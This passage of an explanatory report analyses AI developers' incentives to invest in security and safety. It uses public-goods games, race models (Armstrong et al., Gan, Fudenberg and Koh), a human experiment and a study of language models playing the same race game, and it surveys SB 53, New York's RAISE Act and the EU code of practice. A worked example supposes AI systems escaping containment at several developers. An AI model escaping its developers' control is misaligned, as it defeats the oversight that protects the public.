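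Varian expects identical firms to settle at the highest equilibrium, since they all prefer it. Grossklags and colleagues doubt that large groups will manage this. If each firm has a 5 per cent chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 23 per cent among five firms and 64 per cent among twenty. In their model, players can also limit their own losses, for example by keeping backups. Suppose the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 4 and backups that remove the loss cost 6. Joint protection is then better than backups only if everyone provides more than two-thirds of the maximum protection. Below that level, they all give up on protection and make backups.

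In Varian's two-firm version of the weakest link, it helps if one firm moves first and the other can see what it does. The first mover knows that its rival will match it, so they reach the highest equilibrium. Under total effort, moving first can increase the risk. Suppose a failure costs one firm 10 and another 8. If they choose at the same time, the first supplies 2.30 units of effort. If the first can commit to doing nothing, the second supplies 2.08, and the chance of failure rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The first firm still gains, because its expected cost, including effort, falls from 3.30 to 1.25.

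### Best shot, and harm to outsiders

In the best-shot case, only the largest effort counts. One of the five firms supplies 2.30 and the rest supply nothing, although the group would do best if that firm supplied 3.91. A law requiring 0.5 from every firm would waste the effort of the other four. The firms may also struggle to agree on which of them should act. Grossklags and colleagues describe players who all protect themselves because nobody else is doing so, then all stop because the others are, and keep repeating this cycle.

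Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where players moved in turn. Free-riding was least common under the weakest link and most common under best shot, as predicted.

The example so far assumes that only the five firms lose from a failure. If outsiders also lose 450, the total loss rises from 50 to 500. The firms still choose the same effort, but the effort levels that are best for everyone are much higher.

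| | What the firms choose | Best for the five firms | Best if outsiders also lose 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30 in all (10% failure) | 3.91 in all (2%) | 6.21 in all (0.2%) |
| Weakest link | Any common level up to 2.30 each (10% or more) | 2.30 each (10%) | 4.61 each (1%) |
| Best shot | 2.30 from one firm (10%) | 3.91 from one firm (2%) | 6.21 from one firm (0.2%) |

When outsiders are harmed, the firms' best equilibrium is no longer good enough, so the weakest-link case loses its main advantage. Assurances can get identical firms to raise their effort to 2.30 but no further, because if the other four were at 4.61, the fifth would be better off by 1.40 if it dropped back to 2.30.

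### Protection that diverts attackers

In these three cases, a firm's protection never hurts the others, but a visible defence can send attackers to its rivals, as a burglar alarm does. In the simplest game in *Multidefender Security Games*, each of n firms has one target worth v and can protect it fully at cost c. The attacker sees how likely each target is to be protected and strikes the one least likely to be. A firm can avoid the attack by being slightly safer than the rest, so the firms keep overtaking one another until all are fully protected.

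When each of n firms has one target worth v and can protect it at cost c, full protection is an equilibrium if v is at least c, because any firm that cut back would become the attacker's only target. But the attacker can destroy just one target, so full protection is worthwhile for the group only if v is at least nc. If five firms each have a target worth 10 and each pays 4 to protect it, they spend 20 to prevent a loss of 10. No firm gains by stopping alone, because it would save 4 and lose 10. The firms therefore do more than the minimum, and spend more than is worthwhile for them as a group.

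Grossklags and colleagues study a harsher version, in which the attack on the least protected player always succeeds and everyone else escapes. Each player wants slightly more protection than the least protected one, so no fixed set of choices is stable. When players randomise, they nearly always spend more than would be best for the group. The group would do better to leave one player exposed or set up a decoy for the attacker.

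These results count only the defenders' losses. If a successful attack also cost outsiders 450, spending 20 to prevent it would be worthwhile. Over-investment is therefore a problem mainly when the harm falls only on the victim. Whether defenders over-invest also depends on how easily attacks spread. On artificial networks of 64 targets, *Multidefender Security Games* finds mostly over-investment when attacks seldom spread and mostly under-investment when they often do.

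*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that firms spend too much on their own defences, which partly just push attackers elsewhere, and too little on pooling signs of attack. Only pooled information can reveal a campaign against many organisations, but each contributor gets only part of the benefit. Bono makes an economic argument for this but does not derive it from a formal model of many defenders. If the argument is right, developers could do far more than the minimum to guard their own systems while contributing hardly anything to shared detection.

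### Which AI risks fit which case

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply Hirshleifer's three cases to AI. They suggest that the joint development of safety standards depends on total effort, basic safeguards wherever AI is built depend on the weakest link, and technical breakthroughs depend on the best shot. They mostly discuss countries. For developers, which case applies depends on which firms can cause a particular harm and who suffers from it.

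If one firm's model is clearly the most capable, the risk that its weights are stolen depends only on that firm's security. If several firms have models that are about equally good, a thief needs only one of them, so the risk to the public depends on the least protected firm, the weakest link. The firms themselves are closer to the game of diversion, because the firm that is robbed bears most of the industry's direct loss and each would rather the thief went elsewhere.

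Bono assumes that attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, so a firm with poor security is not always the most likely target. A thief would do better with a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model worth 100 than with a 20 per cent chance of stealing one worth 30. The weakest-link description therefore fits only firms whose models are close substitutes.

A containment failure at one firm also resembles a weakest link in that the other firms' care cannot undo it. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to a disease that starts in one place and crosses borders. But any firm can fail, not only the least careful. Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious escape in a year and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 17 per cent. Bringing the fifth firm down to 2 per cent would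 reduce this to just under 10 per cent, while halving the risk at the other four would reduce it to 13.5 per cent. Kunreuther and Heal's model and its thresholds are a better guide here than a pure weakest link, because the worst firm matters most but the others also affect the risk.

Even well-intentioned developers can create this risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the idea that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse to AI. As more developers decide independently whether to release a system, it becomes more likely that one will release a dangerous system because it mistakenly believes the system is safe. If each of five developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 41 per cent.

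Shared safety research is the most likely example of a best-shot problem, since every developer can use a method that one of them discovers and publishes. Trout expects firms to do too little exploratory research because the firm that does it pays the whole cost up front, while its rivals share the benefit. But much safety research consists of small improvements to known techniques, which add up as in the total-effort case. When success is uncertain, it may also be worth funding several attempts at a breakthrough. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance, five attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

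Developers may also not share their findings. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a firm a reason to pay for it but also to keep the results secret. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading developers work together on safety research, which would spread the cost and let them all use the results.

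A published method helps only where developers adopt it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so the problem in those cases was adoption. Discovery may thus be a best-shot problem, where one success can help every firm, while adoption is closer to a weakest-link problem, where the risk depends on the firm that does the least.

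Public backlash after one firm's accident is harder to classify as a total-effort or weakest-link risk. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where American operators learned from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that they were "hostages of each other". The Chernobyl accident strengthened successful anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland, whose operators had nothing to do with it. If the public judges all AI developers by the worst of them, the industry's reputation depends on its weakest firm.

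Trout nevertheless predicts free-riding. This does not happen in a pure weakest-link game between identical firms, because a firm that cut corners would become the weakest link and suffer for it. Trout's prediction makes more sense if every developer is a separate possible source of an accident, because each then decides how much risk to add while most of the harm falls on its rivals. The backlash might also be selective. Trout thinks ordinary customers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well. If they can also tell careful developers from careless ones, an accident at one firm could send customers to its rivals. Trout had no AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island to test this against.

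### The cost of choosing the wrong case

Suppose each of the five firms does the required 0.5, and a government persuades the most willing of them to do 2.5. If total effort determines the risk, the chance of failure falls from 8 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the weakest firm determines it, the chance stays at 61 per cent, though spreading the same extra effort equally would bring every firm to 0.9 and reduce it to 41 per cent. Praising or subsidising the leading firm therefore helps only if total effort determines the risk.

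The opposite mistake is to rely on promises where total effort determines the risk. If four firms credibly promise to do 2.30 each, a fifth will match them when the weakest firm determines the risk, but when total effort does, it will do only its legal minimum because the others' combined effort already exceeds the total it wanted. If research is a best shot, requiring every developer to run the same programme would mean paying five times for one result. Varian also finds that the appropriate liability rule can differ between cases.

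Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn against acting at the wrong level. It wastes time to negotiate an international agreement if single organisations can solve the problem, or to press individual firms if only coordination between countries will work.

Few real risks fit one case exactly. Grossklags and colleagues quote Hirshleifer's remark that there are "all kinds of intermediate cases and combinations", such as the average of the best and worst efforts. One test is to compare how much the risk would fall if only the most careful firm improved with how much it would fall if only the least careful one did. When a thief can choose among five equally good models, better security at the best-protected firm does not reduce the risk to the public. When developers pool reports of attacks, a better contribution from any of them helps.

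## Adding the advantage of being first

The analysis so far has counted only the money firms spend on protection. In a race, protection also slows them down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that protection takes.

In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, each firm's dominant strategy is to protect itself when protection costs 150. Suppose the firms also compete for a prize of 600, and each has an even chance of winning if they release at the same time. If one firm delays its release to add protection and its rival does not, the delaying firm's chance falls to 40 per cent. The delay lowers its expected winnings by 60 and raises its rival's by 60.

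If B does only the minimum, A's expected cost is now 280 if it also does the minimum and 310 if it adds protection. If B adds protection, A's expected cost is 140 if it does the minimum and 150 if it adds protection. Doing the minimum is now the dominant strategy, although each firm's expected cost would be 150 if both added protection and 280 if neither did. A prize of 400 would instead produce a coordination game. With a prize of 200, adding protection would still be dominant.

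The prize gives each firm a reason to hurry, but the two together gain nothing from hurrying, since one of them will win it anyway. Also, not every precaution delays a release. A firm can often improve the security of its servers while it trains a model, so a race probably weakens the case for long testing before release more than the case for guarding the weights.

### The original race model

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

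Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

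s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the payoffs imply that a team's best safety level is 0.33 if its rival is completely reckless and 0.82 if its rival is completely careful. A team therefore always wants some protection, and wants more if its rival is more careful, so taking no precautions is not a dominant strategy. If the law required a safety level of 0.2, both teams would exceed it.

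The outcome is much worse when cutting corners matters more than skill. If μ is 0.1, the equilibrium safety level is only 0.05. But a team facing a completely careful rival would do best with a safety level of about 0.91, because a small cut is enough to win. Each team wants to be slightly less safe than the other, so both keep cutting until almost no safety is left. This race to the bottom can happen without a dominant strategy. One team's promise to be careful would not stop it, since the other would still want to cut a little.

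### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the prize contributes. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each advance, but also exposes the labs for longer to the danger from the models they already have.

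Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, labs that spend half their computing power on research finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A month's delay reduces the value of a lab's expected gains by 0.25 per cent because they arrive later. It also makes the lab less likely to beat its rivals to the commercial prize. Each lab starts with a one-in-three chance of winning, and the delay lowers this by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, so the lower chance reduces the value of the lab's expected gains by another 2.5 per cent.

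The lab will therefore accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 2.75 per cent. (Gan adds up the monthly risks, so these figures are close to percentage points of probability only when the risk is small.) Since the lab is one of three equal sources of risk, a month's delay by all three would have to lower the risk by 8.25 per cent before any of them would delay. If they decided jointly, none would lose ground, and they would accept a month's delay that lowered the risk by only 0.25 per cent.

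Gan splits the racing lab's hurdle of 8.25 per cent into three parts. Discounting later gains adds 0.25 percentage points, the contest for the prize adds 7.5, and an externality adds 0.5 because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the externality or both.

| | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
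|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference and removing it second eliminates 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. The average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

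These numbers come from an assumption, not from measurements of a real market. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. Gan attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality cannot explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, those two factors explain all of the spending, and labs would devote at least half their computing power to research even without a contest. Labs that believe the danger is small may therefore hurry for reasons that have little to do with the prize.

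The labs' problem in this model is close to a prisoner's dilemma, although no single speed is dominant, since a lab's best choice depends on what its rivals do. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent that a common rule would achieve. The lab that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

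Gan holds safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so the model concerns speed more than precautions. A lab that could choose would move computing power from customers to safety, because the model leaves out revenue from customers. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent to safety, the labs would race harder, putting all the remaining 75 per cent into research, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

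### Slowing down together

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g below 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

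A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. "Pacing" means staying level with the safety threshold, where there is no risk, and "racing" means advancing at full speed.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm is racing anyway, the other gives up growth of (1 − g)α by pacing. The second amount is larger because the firm that slows down still suffers from its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

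One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep pacing together. By racing, each can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. This is the closest the model comes to the claim that a firm gains by neglecting safety regardless of its rivals. But the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because both earn more by racing together than by pacing together. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model when protection costs 300, only outsiders would want the firms to behave differently.

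When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 0.9, two firms that are level each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. This is a coordination game, because neither firm can get the better result alone. Against a rival that always races, a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by first slowing down until the rival catches up, so it loses little by being the only one to slow down.

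Above 1, endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm at the safety threshold gains by pacing for a while, even when its rival never slows down.

A leader that is already far above the safety threshold will keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or firms take a longer view of profits. But the firms in this model cannot fund faster safety research, since g is fixed. They also count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

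### What rivals can see

Knowing more about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities.

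When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To win, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to lower its safety as long as s is at most Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 can choose a safety level as high as 0.8 without being undercut, while one ahead by 0.1 can choose only 0.1.

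Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. They assume a firm can develop a model internally for some time before it deploys the model and its rival finds out. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth only 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and races too. If the rival never found out, racing would be worth 0.42, so the firm would break an agreement to pace. A long enough delay in discovery therefore turns the coordination game into something like a prisoner's dilemma. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing no matter how long the delay is.

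The models disagree because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use information to see how many corners they must cut to win, but not to respond to a rival that breaks its word. AI developers release new systems every few months, so the model in which firms can respond seems closer to their situation, at least until a race nears its end. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help reveal broken promises sooner.

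### The number of competitors

More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. In the original model, with μ and e at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. But when each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can make the race safer. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

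Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs a wide range of tasks at least as well as people do. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the firms together spend more of it on speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

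Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, yet the firms still race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where both work, the firms race because a catastrophe would hurt each of them whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Conitzer's neighbours in the flammable duplex reason the same way.

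Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Taxing or restricting computing power may therefore not always reduce risk.

Cutting safety as far as possible is not a dominant strategy in this model either. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan, however, finds that rivals do not always slow down. With two labs, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down. With three, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without it, and with four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below these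 thresholds, the rivals speed up.

Gan also finds that two racing labs would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, three would spend 50 per cent and four would spend 95 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would be 53, 75 and 81 per cent respectively. These figures assume that the danger from each lab shrinks as the number of labs grows. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as the existing ones, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

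### An experiment with people

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an experiment on how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

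| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Players moved forward one step for a safe choice and one and a half steps for an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize.

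Players who won or tied also risked losing everything, including the prize, if they had made unsafe choices. The risk for a player who was unsafe in every round was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and being unsafe in only half the rounds halved it. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds.

Being unsafe is the dominant choice in a single round, since 2.4 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0.6. Both players also earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma.

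Over the whole race, the risk of a setback changes this, and the game's thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921 follow from the payoffs. Suppose each player must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, and the race lasts nine rounds. Two safe players get 59 each, which is 9 from the rounds plus 50 for half the prize. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe player would get 121.6 if it avoided the setback. Being unsafe is the better choice only if 121.6 × (1 − p) is more than 59, where p is the maximum risk, so p must be below about 0.515.

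Two unsafe players each expect 68 × (1 − p). A player who switched to always playing safe would lose the race but keep 5.4, which is better once p exceeds about 0.921.

These thresholds change if players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With all four strategies available, unsafe play is still the equilibrium at a maximum risk of 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy loses the race by half a step but keeps 16.6, while a player who is always unsafe can expect only 6.8.

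### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier gambling task, did not predict how often they were unsafe.

After seeing how these players behaved, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. According to their statistics and discussion, this group made unsafe choices somewhat more often than the other two, though one figure caption gives the reverse. Players often made unsafe choices at every level of risk.

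The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence that players took risks because they were falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to be unsafe after a round in which both players had been safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

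The finding about the opponent's last move is stronger, but it also depends on the method. The preregistered regression accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the game. In that regression, the effect of the opponent's last move is smaller and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

The exploratory results suggest that players' choices depended on their opponent's last move. That move should not have mattered if players had treated unsafe development as the best choice whatever their rivals did, so the results count against "regardless of rivals" as a description of behaviour. They do not settle whether unsafe play was dominant in the payoffs, since people also return favours and retaliate in games where doing so costs them money. But when the risk is high, the best strategy under these payoffs does depend on the opponent.

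The game cannot show how AI developers behave. Its players were individuals making a few quick decisions for small sums, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and reputations. Every player faced a single rival, and the researchers did not vary the competition, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out catastrophes that hurt all the competitors and harm to third parties.

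Because losers escape the setback, a player too far behind to catch up could be unsafe at no risk and earn more in each round. Some unsafe play that looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be a sensible response to the rules. A real developer that trails its rivals can still suffer a theft or a lawsuit.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported giving the same game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They extended the game to as many as five players, using a formula that lowers the payoff for playing safe as the group grows. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 in a five-player game.

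The models used different strategies. Some were unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to risk, to their opponents' moves and to being ahead or behind. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less safe.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or relabeling its choices, could change its later choices even though the rules were the same. A model's unsafe choice may therefore reflect a miscalculation or the wording of the prompt. The study shows that language models are a poor substitute for people in this game and provides little evidence about the companies that build them.

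### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also make firms safer if their customers notice the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), by Nikita Tsoy, models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several firms that use it in competing products. The supplier first decides how much safety training to provide and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before competing for customers.

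The firms bear the cost of accidents such as bad advice or offensive replies, so safety training lowers a firm's cost per sale, with diminishing returns. The firm can then sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals.

Tsoy's profit formula shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose two firms sell products with a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. No customer would pay more than 100, and each sale costs a firm 50, including the cost of accidents. Safety training would reduce that cost to 40. Profits are measured before paying for the training and scaled so that each firm makes 100 if neither does it. If only one firm does the training, its profit rises to 178 and its rival's falls to 75. If both do it, each makes 144.

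Now suppose the training costs 60. If its rival does not pay for the training, a firm gets 118 by paying and 100 by not paying. If its rival does pay, the firm gets 84 by paying and 75 by not paying. Investing in safety is therefore the dominant strategy, so both firms invest and get 84 each, less than the 100 each would have made if neither had invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which firms are tempted to provide more safety, and customers benefit.

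Tsoy finds more generally that competition usually leads firms that use a model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Competition therefore need not push safety down to the required minimum. The extra investment is not necessarily too much for society, since lower costs also benefit customers.

The model's supplier may still invest too little in safety. Its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the supplier has to negotiate for a share of that benefit and may not recover the full value. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum raises investment in safety, though a weak minimum can backfire in an earlier theoretical model of a supplier and a single customer firm.

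Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so it has no race between developers. It also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only accidents that cost money to the firms using the AI. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same AI to plan a cyberattack on someone else.

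## Checking whether AI developers do only the minimum

Customers can often tell when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer can see how well the company protects its model weights. Outsiders have to rely on laws, published policies, independent reviews and the companies' own announcements to test whether developers do only the required minimum.

### What each theory predicts

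If doing the minimum is a dominant strategy for every developer, we should see them all doing only the minimum. One might exceed it by mistake or as an experiment, but not for long, and its rivals would not follow. In a coordination game, developers should raise or lower their security together and make promises that depend on what their rivals do. A third possibility is that extra protection pays for itself whatever rivals do, as it does in Kunreuther and Heal's example when protection costs 150.

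| | The minimum is dominant | Coordination game | Extra protection is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | At the minimum | All low or all high | Above the minimum |
| When a rival improves | No change | Others follow | No change |
| Promises to do more | Empty | Conditional on rivals | Unconditional |

These patterns are easy to misread. Firms may improve together because the same event, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, alarmed them all. In a coordination game, they may all do the minimum because none expects the others to do more. And if the firms' total effort determines the risk, a firm would be expected to do less when a rival improves.

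The predictions also apply to each kind of protection separately. A developer may go well beyond the law in guarding its servers and still report only the incidents it has to.

### The legal minimum in late 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has become a template for other American states. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, each of these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it stops insiders and outsiders from stealing or altering unreleased model weights.

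Under SB 53, a developer that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of security, so a developer that promised little and kept its promise would comply.

The duty to report is also narrow. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

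New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes duties much like California's, with the same narrow definition of an incident. But developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines will start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. A new state office will also have broad power to make rules, which California did not give its agency. The bill's text, on the New York State Senate's website, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter.

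New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. It required reasonable cybersecurity and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Neither duty appears in DWT's summary of the amended law. New York thus went from setting a vague standard to asking companies to set their own.

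Other states have taken the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks, and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs more capacity for evaluation. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

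The European Union demands more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and adopt measures designed to stop them. They must also report serious security breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

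The EU's fines are larger too, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that saved $10 million by skipping a measure it had promised would still be $9 million ahead after paying the fine for one violation. Lawsuits or bad publicity might offset that gain.

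Nothing else currently adds much to the legal minimum, because the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and the main federal proposals are not yet law.

### When a company writes its own minimum

SB 53 lets the state fine a company for falling short of its own framework, so a company that promises more in its framework raises the minimum it is required to do. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to promise less than it plans to do. The company can lower the minimum later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

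Anthropic seems to have separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Zvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents also suggests that Anthropic wants to do some things it does not want to be legally obliged to do, which would make little sense if it always gained by doing only the minimum.

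Bunching at the minimum is hard to detect when developers write their own minimums. If each developer does exactly what its framework promises, all of them are at their required minimum, even if one protects its weights against foreign intelligence services and another barely protects them at all. It is more useful to compare developers with what the law requires of everyone. American law requires so little on security that almost any serious programme exceeds it.

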